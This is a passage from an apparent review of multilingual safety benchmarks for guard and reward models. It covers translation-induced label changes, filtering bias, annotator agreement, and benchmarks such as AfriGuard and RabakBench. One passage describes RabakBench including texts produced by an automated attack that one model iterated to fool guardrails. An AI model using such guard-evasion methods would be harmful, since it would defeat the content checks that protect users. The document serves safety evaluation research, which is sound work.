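Automatic quality estimation uses a model trained to predict how people would rate a translation, given only the source and the translation. Al Sahili and colleagues used a model called CometKiwi and got an average score of 0.84. The score reflects general quality, so one wrong word may lower it only slightly, even if that word changes the meaning of the whole request. Scores also aren't comparable between languages. Bengali had the highest average, 0.86, but in a separate check of harmfulness, more labels appeared to change in Bengali than in most of the other languages.

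Embedding similarity turns the source and the translation into vectors and measures the angle between them. Sentences on the same topic have similar vectors, so the measure is good at finding a translation of the wrong sentence or one with a large omission. It is much less sensitive to a lost negation, or to a request for instructions that has become a general question about the subject.

Back-translation puts the translated text back into English, preferably with a different system, and compares the result with the original. A person who can't read the target language can then look for errors. However, the second translation adds errors of its own and can hide errors in the first. If a translator renders an English idiom word for word, the second system may restore the idiom, though a native speaker would find the translation baffling.

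A low similarity score after back-translation can be a sign of natural writing. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite translated prompts with slang and references to local places and foods, then translated them back into English. They treated prompts that were further from the English original as harder training examples. A team that filters out translations with low similarity would lose much of this material and keep the wording closest to English.

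None of these measures shows whether a prompt's label is still correct after translation. The next table compares two of them with the share of prompts that a judge model labelled the same way in English and in translation.

| English source | Quality estimate | Embedding similarity | Same label in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.854 | 0.862 | 99.2% |
| XSTest | 0.858 | 0.881 | 90.2% |
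| JBB-Behaviors | 0.858 | 0.841 | 89.7% |

XSTest does better than StrongREJECT on both general measures but has far more apparent label changes. StrongREJECT's requests are blatant, so they remain harmful even when translated clumsily. XSTest and JBB-Behaviors contain borderline contrasts, where a small shift in wording matters more and the judge is also more likely to be inconsistent.

### When the label no longer fits

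Label preservation means that a translated item still deserves the label of its source. Suppose a share f of the harmful prompts becomes harmless in translation, while the test set still lists them as harmful. The guard flags the unchanged prompts at its normal recall and the changed ones at its false positive rate, so

measured recall = (1 − f) × recall + f × false positive rate.

With a recall of 0.80, a false positive rate of 0.10 and f = 0.067, the guard appears to have a recall of 0.753. It loses almost five points for correctly letting harmless text through. (The formula assumes that the guard treats the changed prompts like the other safe ones. They will often be borderline, in which case it would flag more of them and the loss would be smaller.)

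The same thing can happen in the other direction. If a share g of the safe prompts becomes harmful,

measured false positive rate = (1 − g) × false positive rate + g × recall.

This error can be far more serious in relative terms. Suppose a guard has a false positive rate of 0.8%, the rate needed for 50% precision when 1% of prompts are harmful. If one safe prompt in 100 becomes harmful in translation, the guard's measured false positive rate will be 1.6%, and its estimated precision will fall to about a third.

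Al Sahili and colleagues tried to measure such changes with Gemma-3-12B, a language model from a different family than the translator. It labelled 1,213 safety prompts as harmful or harmless in English and in all 11 languages, without seeing the other versions. The translation's label matched the English one in 92.6% of cases, from 91.2% in Persian to 94.3% in Russian. Of the prompts labelled harmful in English, 6.7% were labelled harmless after translation, which is the source of the value of f above. The study doesn't give g, but 7.4% of all labels changed, which implies that changes were slightly more common among prompts labelled harmless in English.

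We can't treat 6.7% as the rate of translation error, because even in English, Gemma agreed with the datasets' labels on only 88.7% of the prompts. When its verdict changes after translation, the translator may have altered the request, the prompt may be a borderline case that Gemma classifies inconsistently, or Gemma may be less accurate in the target language.

In the published figures, Gemma agreed with the original labels on an average of 86.7% of the translations, two points less than in English. There are only two possible labels, so every changed verdict moves either towards the original label or away from it, and 7.4 changes per 100 prompts with a net loss of two means about 4.7 moves away and 2.7 towards. A faulty translation is unlikely to make a judge start agreeing with the original label, so much of the disagreement is probably noise in Gemma's verdicts. Al Sahili and colleagues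 take the fall in agreement, at most 3.5 points in any language, as a rough indication of how many labels translation changed. But even that fall could come from Gemma's weaker grasp of the other languages.

Gemma's ratings also depended heavily on how the team put the question. When the team showed it each translation next to its source, it rated 99.6% of them as preserving the intent or, for the mathematics problems, the content. A judge given both texts may be too lenient, because a fluent translation on the same subject looks right. If only 0.3% of harmful prompts had become harmless in translation, the guard in the example would have a measured recall of 0.798 instead of 0.753.

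Bilingual people would have to label both versions to settle this. Al Sahili and colleagues have planned such a check but haven't published results. Their sample has 15 items per language, ten of them safety prompts. If translation changed the label of one safety prompt in 15, about half of all samples of ten would contain no changed prompt. Pooling the 11 languages would give a better estimate of the overall rate of changed labels, but not of the rate in any single language.

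A rough estimate of how many labels change in translation still helps in deciding which results to believe. Al Sahili and colleagues also ran two small chat models on the translated prompts. They measured the models' own refusals, but the same arithmetic applies. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in English and 69.5% in Turkish. If translation had made 10% of the prompts harmless, that would explain at most ten points of the 28-point drop, so most of the drop must have another cause.

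The results for Qwen2.5-7B are less clear. It refused 6.4% of the safe XSTest prompts in English, 13.0% in Chinese and 23.7% in Bengali. It refused 81.5% of the unsafe prompts in English. If one safe prompt in ten had become unsafe in translation, we would expect it to refuse about 14% of the prompts labelled safe. Faulty labels could therefore explain all of the increase in Chinese, but not all of the increase in Bengali.

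### What human checks have found

For each of PolyGuard's 16 languages other than English, Kumar and colleagues had three annotators review each of 50 items. The annotators rated the translation from 0 to 100, then labelled the English text and the translation as harmful or safe. Translation quality averaged 81. Agreement between annotators on the safety labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which uses the same scale as kappa), averaged 0.46 according to the paper's text, though the values listed for individual languages average about 0.41. The majority labels for the English and translated versions agreed much better, with an alpha of 0.94.

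Because the sample was balanced between harmful and safe items, these values can be converted into approximate counts of changed labels. An alpha of 0.96, the most common value, corresponds to one changed label in 50. Japanese had the lowest value, 0.76, which corresponds to six in 50. Across all 16 languages, roughly 23 of 800 labels changed, or 3%.

This is better evidence than a judge model's verdicts, but it probably makes translation look somewhat safer than it is. The same people labelled both versions, so someone who had just called the English text harmful may have been inclined to repeat the answer. Annotators also disagreed a lot about what counts as harmful. The 50 items were split between training and test data, which the team had given to different translators, so only about 25 per language tell us about the test set. Even for French, Spanish and Swedish, where no majority label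 changed, a sample of 50 is small enough that the true rate of change could be as high as about 6%.

XSafety had more thorough proofreading. Professional translators corrected the machine translations and adapted the wording where necessary. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports two rounds of proofreading, after which more than 99% of a random 10% sample passed inspection. This pass rate doesn't measure how often labels remained correct after translation, and it can't make up for a missing label in the source.

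*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to reduce human correction. Google Translate or a language model produces a draft. A model then scores the draft against requirements specific to safety tests, such as whether the harmful intent is intact and whether the text suits the local culture. If the score is too low, a language model revises the draft. People then review and correct the result.

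The team checked the method on random samples of 500 items from its Bengali and Malay data. Plain translation by a language model had an error rate of 71% in Bengali and 36% in Malay. After the full process, human inspectors found errors in 12% of the Bengali items and 3% of the Malay items. These rates aren't estimates of f, since a translation can be clumsy or culturally out of place without changing the label. But they show that plain translation can be much worse in one low-resource language than in another, and that even after refinement, the error rate in Bengali was four times that in Malay.

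Ning and colleagues also had four language models rate the severity of every entry and people review the ratings, rather than relying on the English labels alone. Relabelling avoids the assumption that a label still applies after translation, but it gives up some of the savings that made translation attractive.

### Filters that can make the test easier

Joshi and colleagues automated the label check with a back-translation filter. They translated each English text into the target language and back, ran an English guard model on the original and the back-translation, and kept the item if both got the same label. The advantage is that the check doesn't require a model that understands Thai or Hindi. They acknowledge that the filter also discards good translations when the error occurs in translating back to English.

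The filter can also miss bad translations. If the guard fails to detect the harm in the original, it may fail on the back-translation too, and the item passes regardless of translation quality. The filter is also most likely to remove borderline prompts, because a slight change of wording is enough to change the guard's verdict on them. This may be acceptable for training data, but in a test set it removes the hard cases and makes the guards look better.

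The CultureGuard data may show this effect. Before translating, Joshi and colleagues had a language model adapt culturally specific prompts to each target culture. Two guards, one of them PolyGuard, and two general models then voted on the adapted prompts, and the team kept only those whose original label matched the majority vote. PolyGuard's F1 on these prompts was 88.8 in English but averaged 95.9 across the other eight languages.

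PolyGuard is unlikely to be better at detecting harm in Arabic and Japanese than in English. Granite Guardian, which wasn't used in the vote, also scored higher in five of the eight languages than in English, so the vote seems to have removed items that guards get wrong. A larger share of harmful prompts among the remaining items would also raise F1. In either case, the scores in the other languages aren't comparable with the English score.

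Yang and colleagues used a more direct filter when building MrGuard. GPT-4o-mini assessed each translated prompt again, and the team dropped any prompt whose new label conflicted with the English one. They did this only for training data. Filtering a test set this way would leave only the prompts that GPT-4o-mini classifies correctly.

### Wording that stays close to English

Even a translation with the right meaning and label may be unlike anything a speaker would type. It tends to keep English sentence structure and ways of phrasing requests, and it has little slang or misspelling. A guard trained on English or translated English may classify such text more accurately than real messages, and its measured recall would then overstate its recall in everyday use. Label changes bias measured recall in the opposite direction, so the two errors could partly cancel without anyone noticing.

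The most direct test would be to run one guard on translated prompts and on native-authored prompts that ask for the same things. PolyGuard provides less direct evidence. Kumar and colleagues trained one version of their guard only on translated data and another only on real multilingual conversations. On their translated test set, the Qwen-based guard had an F1 of 85.0 when trained on translations and 64.7 when trained on conversations. On a group of other multilingual test sets, both versions scored 74.6.

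That 20-point advantage for the guard trained on translations probably comes mostly from a shared source. Its training data and the test set came from the same English dataset, so it could have learned the test's topics and labelling rules in training. The other test sets also consist mostly of translated prompts, but from different English sources. If translated wording explained the gap, the guard trained on conversations should have fallen behind on those too. It didn't, and neither did a version of it based on another model of similar size, although a much smaller version fell behind by five points.

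PolyGuard's F1 on translated Thai prompts was 83.5 in Joshi and colleagues' tests, while Kumar and colleagues found that it caught only 46.5% of toxic tweets in Thai. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the tweets are a different kind of text with a different standard of harm, and the second figure is recall, not F1. Ning and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models produced more toxic output in response to naturally occurring text than to translated text, but that concerns what the models write, not how well guards detect it.

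So there is some reason to expect translated tests to overstate the accuracy of guard models, but there is no good estimate of by how much. The effect probably also varies with the type of harm. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026), which presents a benchmark written in Bengali, argues that translation preserves a request's intent but misses harms specific to Bengali culture. Even an accurately translated set contains no prompts about harms missing from the English original, so a guard's score on it doesn't measure how well the guard detects them.

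## Writing and labelling a test set in the language itself

A test set needs local material to measure whether a guard recognises local harms, such as a charity scam aimed at refugees in Goma or a slur from a Singaporean web forum. Projects vary widely in how much speakers of the language contribute. In some, a language model invents local situations and speakers only check them, while in others speakers write every prompt.

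### AfriGuard: scenarios from a model, checks from speakers

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, present a dataset in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They built it in six steps.

1. The team drew up ten categories of harm from the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, an English benchmark, published work on AI safety in Africa, and meetings with two experts on AI governance there.
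2. Grok 3, a language model from xAI, wrote about 500 scenarios per language in English, each set in a country where people speak the language. Other models knew too little about current local events or refused to write about sensitive topics.
3. Three native speakers rated each scenario for plausibility and cultural authenticity.
4. Grok 3 wrote two safe and two unsafe English prompts for each scenario.
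5. Three native speakers labelled each English prompt as safe or unsafe and chose its category.
6. Google Translate put the prompts into the target language, and speakers corrected the results.

One Swahili scenario is about fraudsters who pose as aid organisations for refugees in Goma, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. A safe prompt asks how to register a charity there legally, while an unsafe one asks for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. Because the two prompts share a setting, a guard can't score well just by reacting to place names or sensitive topics.

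Each language has between 982 and 1,000 test prompts, drawn from about 250 scenarios that don't appear in the training data, so a guard trained on AfriGuard can't memorise the test scenarios. But Grok 3 wrote both the training and the test prompts, so the guard can still learn how Grok 3 words an unsafe request. The team's own small guard, which competes with models up to 30 times its size, probably benefits from this. PolyGuard had a similar advantage on a test set that came from the same source as its training data.

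The speakers had limited influence on the content. They judged situations they hadn't chosen, and a rating of 3 out of 5 was enough to pass. At least 98.8% of the situations passed in nine of the languages, but only about 85% did in Wolof. When annotators didn't recognise a scenario, the team searched for articles or Facebook posts about similar events. These searches could confirm that a harm was real, but they couldn't add harms that Grok 3 had left out.

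### Low scores from opposite errors

Azime and colleagues ran several guard models on AfriGuard, and nearly half had a weighted F1 of 53.1% or less in the African languages. Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe prompts, weighted by the number of prompts of each kind. On a balanced test, random guessing would score about 50% and flagging every prompt would score 33%, so these guards did little better than chance.

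Two very different guards can have the same low score, as these invented examples show.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard that misses most harm | 20% | 2% | 52% |
| Guard that flags most safe prompts | 98% | 80% | 52% |

The first lets through four out of five harmful requests, while the second blocks four out of five harmless ones. Both failures occur in AfriGuard, where Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm and most of the other guards tended to over-flag. An operator could perhaps adjust the threshold of an over-flagging guard, but only if its scores still separate harmful text from safe text in that language.

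Faulty translations can't explain most of this. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, a general-purpose model adapted to African languages, averaged 90.6% on the same prompts, so most of them must still be meaningful enough to classify. The input format is a more serious concern. Azime and colleagues describe using the same five instruction templates for all models, but guard models are usually meant to be used with the format they were trained on. An unfamiliar format could have lowered the guards' scores in every language.

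Comparing each guard's results in English and in an African language reduces that problem, because the format stays the same. The English prompts came first and the African-language versions are corrected machine translations, although the study calls the English prompts translations. The difference in scores therefore reflects both the guard's weakness in the language and whatever the translation changed. As with other translated tests, the difference also provides little evidence about messages that speakers write from scratch.

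### RabakBench: local text, labels from models

In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) started with forum comments that people in Singapore had written in Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. They used templates to turn some of the comments into requests. They then added Singlish texts from an automated attack, in which one language model generated text to fool five guardrails and another suggested improvements. A person removed results that made no sense or didn't sound local. The resulting benchmark, RabakBench, has 1,341 Singlish texts.

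Six annotators fluent in Singlish labelled only 50 of these texts by hand, and the team then used the Alt-Test to check whether language models could replace them. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares both that person's labels and the model's with those of the other five. The model wins on a text if its label is at least as close to those of the five as the person's label is. The three best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then labelled the whole set by majority vote. Each had a kappa of about 0.7 with the human consensus.

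Fifty texts are enough to rule out a very poor labeller, but they can include only a few examples of a rare harm such as self-harm. The three labelling models also share written instructions, so a questionable instruction can affect all of them. Chua and colleagues criticise guards for treating "jump down MRT track" (Singapore's metro) as a serious self-harm risk, when Singaporeans use it to express frustration. Yet those instructions list a sentence with that phrase as an example of suicidal ideation. A guard that correctly classified it as a figure of speech could be marked wrong.

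GPT-4o mini translated the texts into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using examples that local language professionals had approved. The labels carried over from Singlish. Raters gave the Malay translations an average of 4.09 out of 5, the Chinese 3.83 and the Tamil 2.49. Even the approved Tamil examples averaged only 3.30, partly because many Singlish loanwords have no Tamil equivalent. (There were only two Tamil raters, so one strict person could have lowered both averages.)

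The table gives F1 scores for four of the 13 systems tested. The last row is calculated from the share of harmful texts in the benchmark, which is 76.6%.

| | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
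| A filter that flags everything | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

WildGuard's accuracy really does collapse in Tamil. Its F1 of 2.32% means it caught only 12 to 16 of the roughly 1,027 harmful texts, depending on how many false alarms it raised. Bad translation could be the main cause only if nearly all the Tamil texts had lost their harmful meaning. But the texts were translated from Singlish, so the result isn't evidence about local Tamil. An English test set translated into Tamil would probably have shown the same failure.

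The Singlish column is better evidence about local language. WildGuard's developers reported an average F1 of 86.1% on English benchmarks, so its 78.9% on Singlish is a modest drop. Part of the drop may come from a difference in policy. For example, RabakBench's guidelines class swearing about a long queue as misconduct, but many guardrails would reasonably allow it. The tests also include texts selected because they fooled particular guardrails. Four of those guardrails are among the 13 systems, so comparing them with the others is unfair to them.

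The high scores are harder to interpret than WildGuard's failure. A filter that flagged everything would get an F1 of 86.8%, and no system's average across the four languages is higher. Qwen3Guard may be good at Tamil, or it may flag most Tamil text. We can't tell which from its F1 score without also knowing its false positive rate.

The published margins of error are also misleadingly narrow. Chua and colleagues give an interval of 78.82% to 78.96% for WildGuard in Singlish, but with 1,341 texts the sampling error should be about two percentage points either way. Qwen3Guard averages 82.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard 81.7%, a difference too small to show which is better.

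### RTP-LX and UbuntuGuard: professionals and experts

People shape the wording of RTP-LX more, because professionals adapt its prompts to each of the 28 languages it covers. Mustafa and Wu give it 14 points out of 18, tied with RabakBench for the highest score in their review. Professionals can replace an English insult with one that a native speaker would recognise, but the new insult may be milder or stronger, so somebody has to label the adapted prompt again.

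*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) began with 8,091 queries on difficult subjects, written for an earlier Google project by 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals in six African countries. Abdullahi and colleagues took a subset of the English queries and had GPT-5 write five to eight rules for answering each one. Other language models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. The rules and conversations were translated into the African languages with Google Translate.

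The task is to decide whether the assistant in a conversation broke the rules. In one example, on a subject the experts supplied, a woman in Nigeria asks about becoming a pastor, and the assistant remarks that starting her own ministry could be lucrative. The correct label is "fail" because a rule from GPT-5, not from the experts, forbids presenting the job as a path to quick wealth.

No one labelled each conversation by hand either. A conversation counts as a failure because the language model that wrote it was told to break the rules. The English labels still seem mostly right, since DeepSeek-3.1, which didn't help write the data, had an F1 of 98.4% on them.

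The translated labels are less certain. The team used a GPT-based scorer to rate the translations from 0 to 100, and kept an item only if its rules and conversation both scored above 70. They chose this threshold after four volunteers each checked 20 translations in Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba or Hausa. The filter removed every Tumbuka item, cut Igbo from 388 test items to 98 and Nyanja from 144 to 39, and kept every item in Akan and Ewe.

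That result is suspicious because the rules averaged 95 in Ewe and 43 in Igbo, though Google Translate produced both translations and Igbo has more speakers. The scorer may be worse at noticing errors in Ewe, and none of the volunteers spoke Ewe. When the rules stayed in English, models made the most mistakes on Ewe conversations, at 41%. Abdullahi and colleagues attribute this to the models' poor knowledge of Ewe, but undetected translation errors could have contributed.

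The final test has 2,307 items in ten African languages and 2,449 in English. These are some of the F1 scores:

| | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

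The middle column helps to locate the problem. gpt-oss-safeguard loses 12 points when only the conversation changes language and another seven when the rules do too, so most of its fall doesn't depend on reading translated rules. DynaGuard does better when the rules and conversation are in the same language. (Filtering also means that the English and African-language items aren't exactly the same set, which may account for part of any difference.)

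NeMoGuard and PolyGuard have a separate disadvantage because they apply fixed categories of harm and don't adapt to the rules in each item. They are therefore unlikely to flag bad career advice to a would-be pastor. Their low scores in English reflect this mismatch and are weak evidence of how well they would detect a bomb threat in Hausa.

PolyGuard also appears to do slightly better in the African languages than in English, and Abdullahi and colleagues found that it misses fewer violations in them. This is possibly because it flags more unfamiliar text of every kind, as the over-flagging guards in AfriGuard do. If half the conversations break the rules, as the design suggests, flagging everything would give an F1 of 66.7%. PolyGuard scores below that in all three columns, and CultureGuard barely reaches it when everything is in the African language.

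### Prompts that speakers write themselves

A test set needs no machine translation if native speakers write the prompts. Mustafa and Wu link native-written coverage to projects such as AraSafe for Arabic, IndoSafety for Indonesian and BengaliMoralBench for Bengali. Native writers can use the spelling, slang and mixture of languages they would use in a real message, and include harms that no English benchmark lists.

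A test written by native speakers can still be unrepresentative. AraSafe's contributors supplied an average of about 109 prompts each. If most contributors to such a project live in one country, the score mainly reflects accuracy on that country's dialect and concerns. People who write harmful requests on demand may also choose more obvious examples than someone with a real motive to evade a filter. Because the prompts have no exact English counterparts, a lower score than in English could mean that the prompts are harder.

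### Does local wording make detection harder?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tried to separate wording from content. They used Google Translate to translate harmful prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English set, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers on the team corrected these literal translations, then rewrote each one with local references and ways of speaking, which gave them two versions of much the same request.

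The study tests chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, not guard models. Oppong and colleagues looked for signs of refusal in the models' internal states, which are long lists of numbers. They averaged the states for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe English prompts. The result, r(English), is a direction that earlier research has linked to refusal. They calculated r(target) in the same way for each African language, then measured how much of the English signal it retains:

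retained share = r(target) · r(English) / r(English) · r(English) × 100%.

A value of 100% would mean that harmful prompts in the other language shift the model's state along the English direction as strongly as harmful English prompts do. Most combinations of model and language were below 10%, and some were negative. Swahili in Llama was the highest, at 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for localised ones.

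So localisation made almost no difference in the best case. The models' average probability of producing a standard refusal phrase was also similar, at 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. This doesn't show that local wording is harmless to safety, because a model that almost never refuses the literal version can hardly refuse the localised one less. Hausa also accounts for most of these averages, with 3.57% for literal prompts and 3.95% for localised ones, while each of the other languages is below 0.25%.

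Low refusal rates could have simpler causes than safety training failing to transfer. The models may not understand the language well enough, or may split Amharic words into so many fragments that the internal measurements become unreliable. Oppong and colleagues also acknowledge that their refusal measure depends on standard phrases, which a model may not produce when its output is repetitive or in the wrong language.

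The paired prompts would be more informative with a guard that already handles the literal versions well. If it caught 85% of the literal prompts but only 70% of the localised ones, and annotators confirmed that both versions were harmful, the difference would be good evidence that local wording affects detection. Oppong and colleagues didn't run that test.

### How label errors limit a guard's score

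A guard can look only as good as the labels allow. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random. A perfect guard disagrees with every wrong label, so its measured accuracy is 90%. With e for the share of wrong labels, the general formula is

measured accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e) + (1 − true accuracy) × e.

At e = 0.10, a guard that is truly 90% accurate scores 82%, and one that is truly 80% accurate scores 74%. The better guard still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from ten points to eight.

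Estimates of precision are distorted far more. The perfect guard would have a measured false positive rate of 10%, which implies a precision of only 8% at a prevalence of 1%.

These figures assume random errors. If the guard and the labellers make the same mistakes, the guard can score above the ceiling. This is a risk with RabakBench, where language models supplied the labels and the guards under test are also mostly language models.

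Taking the majority label from several annotators reduces random errors. If three annotators are each right with probability p and err independently, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. When each annotator is right 80% of the time, the majority label is correct 89.6% of the time with three annotators and 94.2% with five. When each is right 90% of the time, three annotators reach 97.2%. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that all the annotators share, such as those caused by a misleading guideline.

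### What high agreement can mean

Developers rarely know how many labels are wrong, so they report annotator agreement as kappa or alpha, which have nearly the same formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If half the items are harmful, two annotators would agree on 50% of items by chance. The chance-corrected agreement of 0.46 in PolyGuard's human check then means that two annotators agreed on 73% of items. If every item has a correct label and annotators err independently, each annotator is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of three is right about 93% of the time. AfriGuard's average agreement score for safe and unsafe labels is 0.985, which means that annotators agreed on more than 99% of items. Under the same assumptions, its majority labels contain almost no errors.

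AfriGuard's high figure has at least three possible explanations. The most obvious is that its prompts are clear-cut. Grok 3 was told to write prompts that were either benign or highly dangerous or illegal, which leaves out most of the difficult cases in between. A guard could do well on such a test and still judge ambiguous requests poorly.

Training also helped the annotators agree. They had backgrounds in fields such as linguistics and translation, and completed trial tasks before starting. They followed written guidelines, which included a rule to prefer "unsafe" when unsure. A rule like this makes people agree on borderline cases, but it also builds a particular policy into the labels, so a guard that lets those cases through appears to miss harm.

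The third possibility is that annotators felt pressure to agree. Where agreement was low, the team told them so and asked them to review their labels. It didn't tell them which items were in dispute, which makes simple copying less likely. But the published figures come from after this review, so they don't measure how well the annotators agreed when they first read the prompts.

The Wolof results deserve particular scrutiny because the three annotators' agreement scores were perfect to three decimal places, both on whether prompts were safe and on which of ten categories they belonged to. The Wolof set has almost 2,000 prompts, and many of the categories overlap. For example, a request for help with a deceptive political fundraising scheme might count as crime, political manipulation or an ethical risk. Clear prompts could explain perfect agreement on safety, but it is hard to believe that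 three people working independently would never disagree about the category.

Azime and colleagues could settle much of this by publishing the scores from before the review, or by asking new annotators to label a sample. Until then, we can probably rely on the AfriGuard labels to separate blatant harm from harmless questions, but the agreement figure is weak evidence about borderline cases.

Annotators may disagree because a request is ambiguous or because they hold different views about what a model should answer, so low agreement isn't always a sign of careless work. Removing every disputed item would raise agreement but make the test easier, as CultureGuard's filters seem to have done. Keeping the individual votes would let evaluators report results for unanimous and disputed items separately.

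### Whose categories of harm?

Translated tests usually keep the original categories as well as the prompts, so a guard's score measures how well it enforces another country's policy in the local language. RabakBench instead bases its definition of hate on the traits protected by Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, including race, religion, age, gender and disability. Sexual orientation isn't one of these traits, so RabakBench classes slurs about it as insults.

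Local categories can therefore give some groups less explicit protection than imported ones. They may still be the right choice for measuring compliance with Singapore's rules, but someone has to decide whether that is the goal. The mismatch matters most for scores by category, because a guard that labels the slur as hate can still flag it as harmful in its overall decision.

AfriGuard combines imported categories with concerns from African policy work. Models had particular trouble with ethical risks, such as emotional manipulation (best F1 about 0.17), and systemic risks, such as attacks on infrastructure (best F1 about 0.33). Azime and colleagues see this as support for consulting local experts about categories. That may be right, but the low scores may also reflect overlapping definitions or models' unfamiliarity with the conventions that annotators learned in training. To separate these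 explanations, one could give a model the annotators' training examples and see whether its scores improve.

A policy-following guard can avoid part of the problem by taking the local rules as input. Chua and colleagues gave RabakBench's categories to gpt-oss-safeguard, but had to match the other guards' categories to the benchmark by hand. Gpt-oss-safeguard did well, but so did Qwen3Guard, which wasn't given the benchmark's categories.

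### What the human work costs

The amount of human work differs more between these projects than their sizes suggest.

| | AfriGuard | RabakBench | UbuntuGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Grok 3 | Forum users and language models | Experts for the questions, language models for the rest |
| Test items | About 9,900 in ten African languages | 5,364 in four languages | 2,307 in ten African languages, 2,449 in English |
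| Source of labels | Three speakers per prompt | Vote of three language models | Instructions to the model that wrote the conversation |
| Main human labelling or checking | About 59,000 safe-or-unsafe labels, including training data | Six people labelled 50 texts, and others gave about 1,800 translation ratings | Four volunteers checked 20 translations each |

AfriGuard needed 30 annotators, ten language coordinators and five other staff, and had support from the Lacuna Fund and Google.org. Azime and colleagues say they paid more than the average daily wage in each country. If each safety label took one minute and annotators earned the $12 an hour that Kumar and colleagues paid, the 59,000 labels would cost roughly $12,000, or $1,200 per language. Choosing categories, correcting translations and coordinating the work would raise the total, perhaps to several times as much. The projected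 cost of Al Sahili and colleagues' machine translations was $97.

Mustafa and Wu observe that benchmarks for low-resource languages often need several institutions as well as outside funding. They cite AfriHate, a hate speech dataset for African languages, along with RTP-LX and BengaliMoralBench.

Even a well-funded test set may have few prompts in each category. AfriGuard has about 500 unsafe test prompts per language, or an average of 50 for each of its ten categories. If a guard catches 80% of 50 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way. The real margin is probably wider, because those 50 prompts come from only about 25 scenarios, and a guard that misses one prompt may well miss the other from the same scenario. A team that wants to know how a guard handles self-harm in Wolof would learn more from new self-harm scenarios than from another thousand prompts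 spread across all subjects.

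## Test sets for preference models

A preference model, also called a reward model, scores answers rather than labelling prompts as harmful or safe. Each test item needs a prompt, an answer that people preferred and an answer that they rejected. The model ranks an item correctly if it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of items ranked correctly, and guessing gives 50%.

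On a harmful prompt, the preferred answer is usually a refusal. A good test also needs harmless prompts that look dangerous, where the preferred answer is the helpful one. Otherwise a model could get full marks by favouring refusals.

### How translation changes the order of two answers

Translation is more likely to invalidate a preference label than a harm label because a preference label depends on the difference between two answers, and that difference may be a single mistake. If the mistake is a grammatical error in one English answer and the translator corrects it, the difference disappears.

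Translation can also reverse which of two answers is better. One English test item asks for two rhymes for "moon". The preferred answer is "Soon, Loon", while the rejected one includes "Clone" and "Nore". Neither list is likely to rhyme when translated word for word, and the rejected one could be the better one by chance.

If translation reverses which answer is better in a share h of the pairs, but the test set keeps the old labels, a preference model with true accuracy A scores (1 − h) × A + h × (1 − A). Wrong labels lower a guard's score in the same way. For A = 0.80 and h = 0.10, the score is 0.74. Erasing the difference between two answers lowers the score half as much. If 10% of the pairs no longer have a better answer, the model matches the old label on about half of them by chance and scores 0.77.

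Reversed pairs don't change the ranking within a language, but they make preference models look worse in languages with poorer translations. (This assumes that models are as accurate on the affected pairs as on the rest. Pairs with small differences are probably both the easiest to reverse and the hardest to rank, which would make the loss smaller.)

### M-RewardBench

*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench, an English test set, into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations and removed items with several errors, items that depend on English (such as rhymes for "moon") and some programming tasks. This left 2,869 of the 2,985 pairs for each language, covering ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

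All the models did worse on average in the other languages than in English. The drop averaged 3% for general language models prompted to compare two answers. It was more than 8% both for classifiers trained to output a score and for models trained with DPO, which can rank answers by the probability they assign to each. Among the ten best models, accuracy on the safety pairs fell by about six points on average. GPT-4 Turbo dropped 3.2 points, and BTRM Qwen 2 7B, a small classifier, dropped 11.7.

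GPT-4 Turbo had the best average, 83.5%, and scored between 82% and 85% in every language. A classifier called Tülu 2.5 13B averaged 67%, which obscures how poorly it did in Hindi. It scored 75% in Portuguese but only 56% in Hindi, which is close to guessing.

Part of the gap could come from the test itself. Gureja and colleagues also translated the pairs with NLLB, a weaker translator, and found that models scored 1 to 3 points higher on the Google version. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%, the formula implies that NLLB reversed an additional 2% to 5% of the pairs. The difference could also arise because bad translations are harder to judge even when the order is still correct. The study didn't test human translations, which might have raised the scores further.

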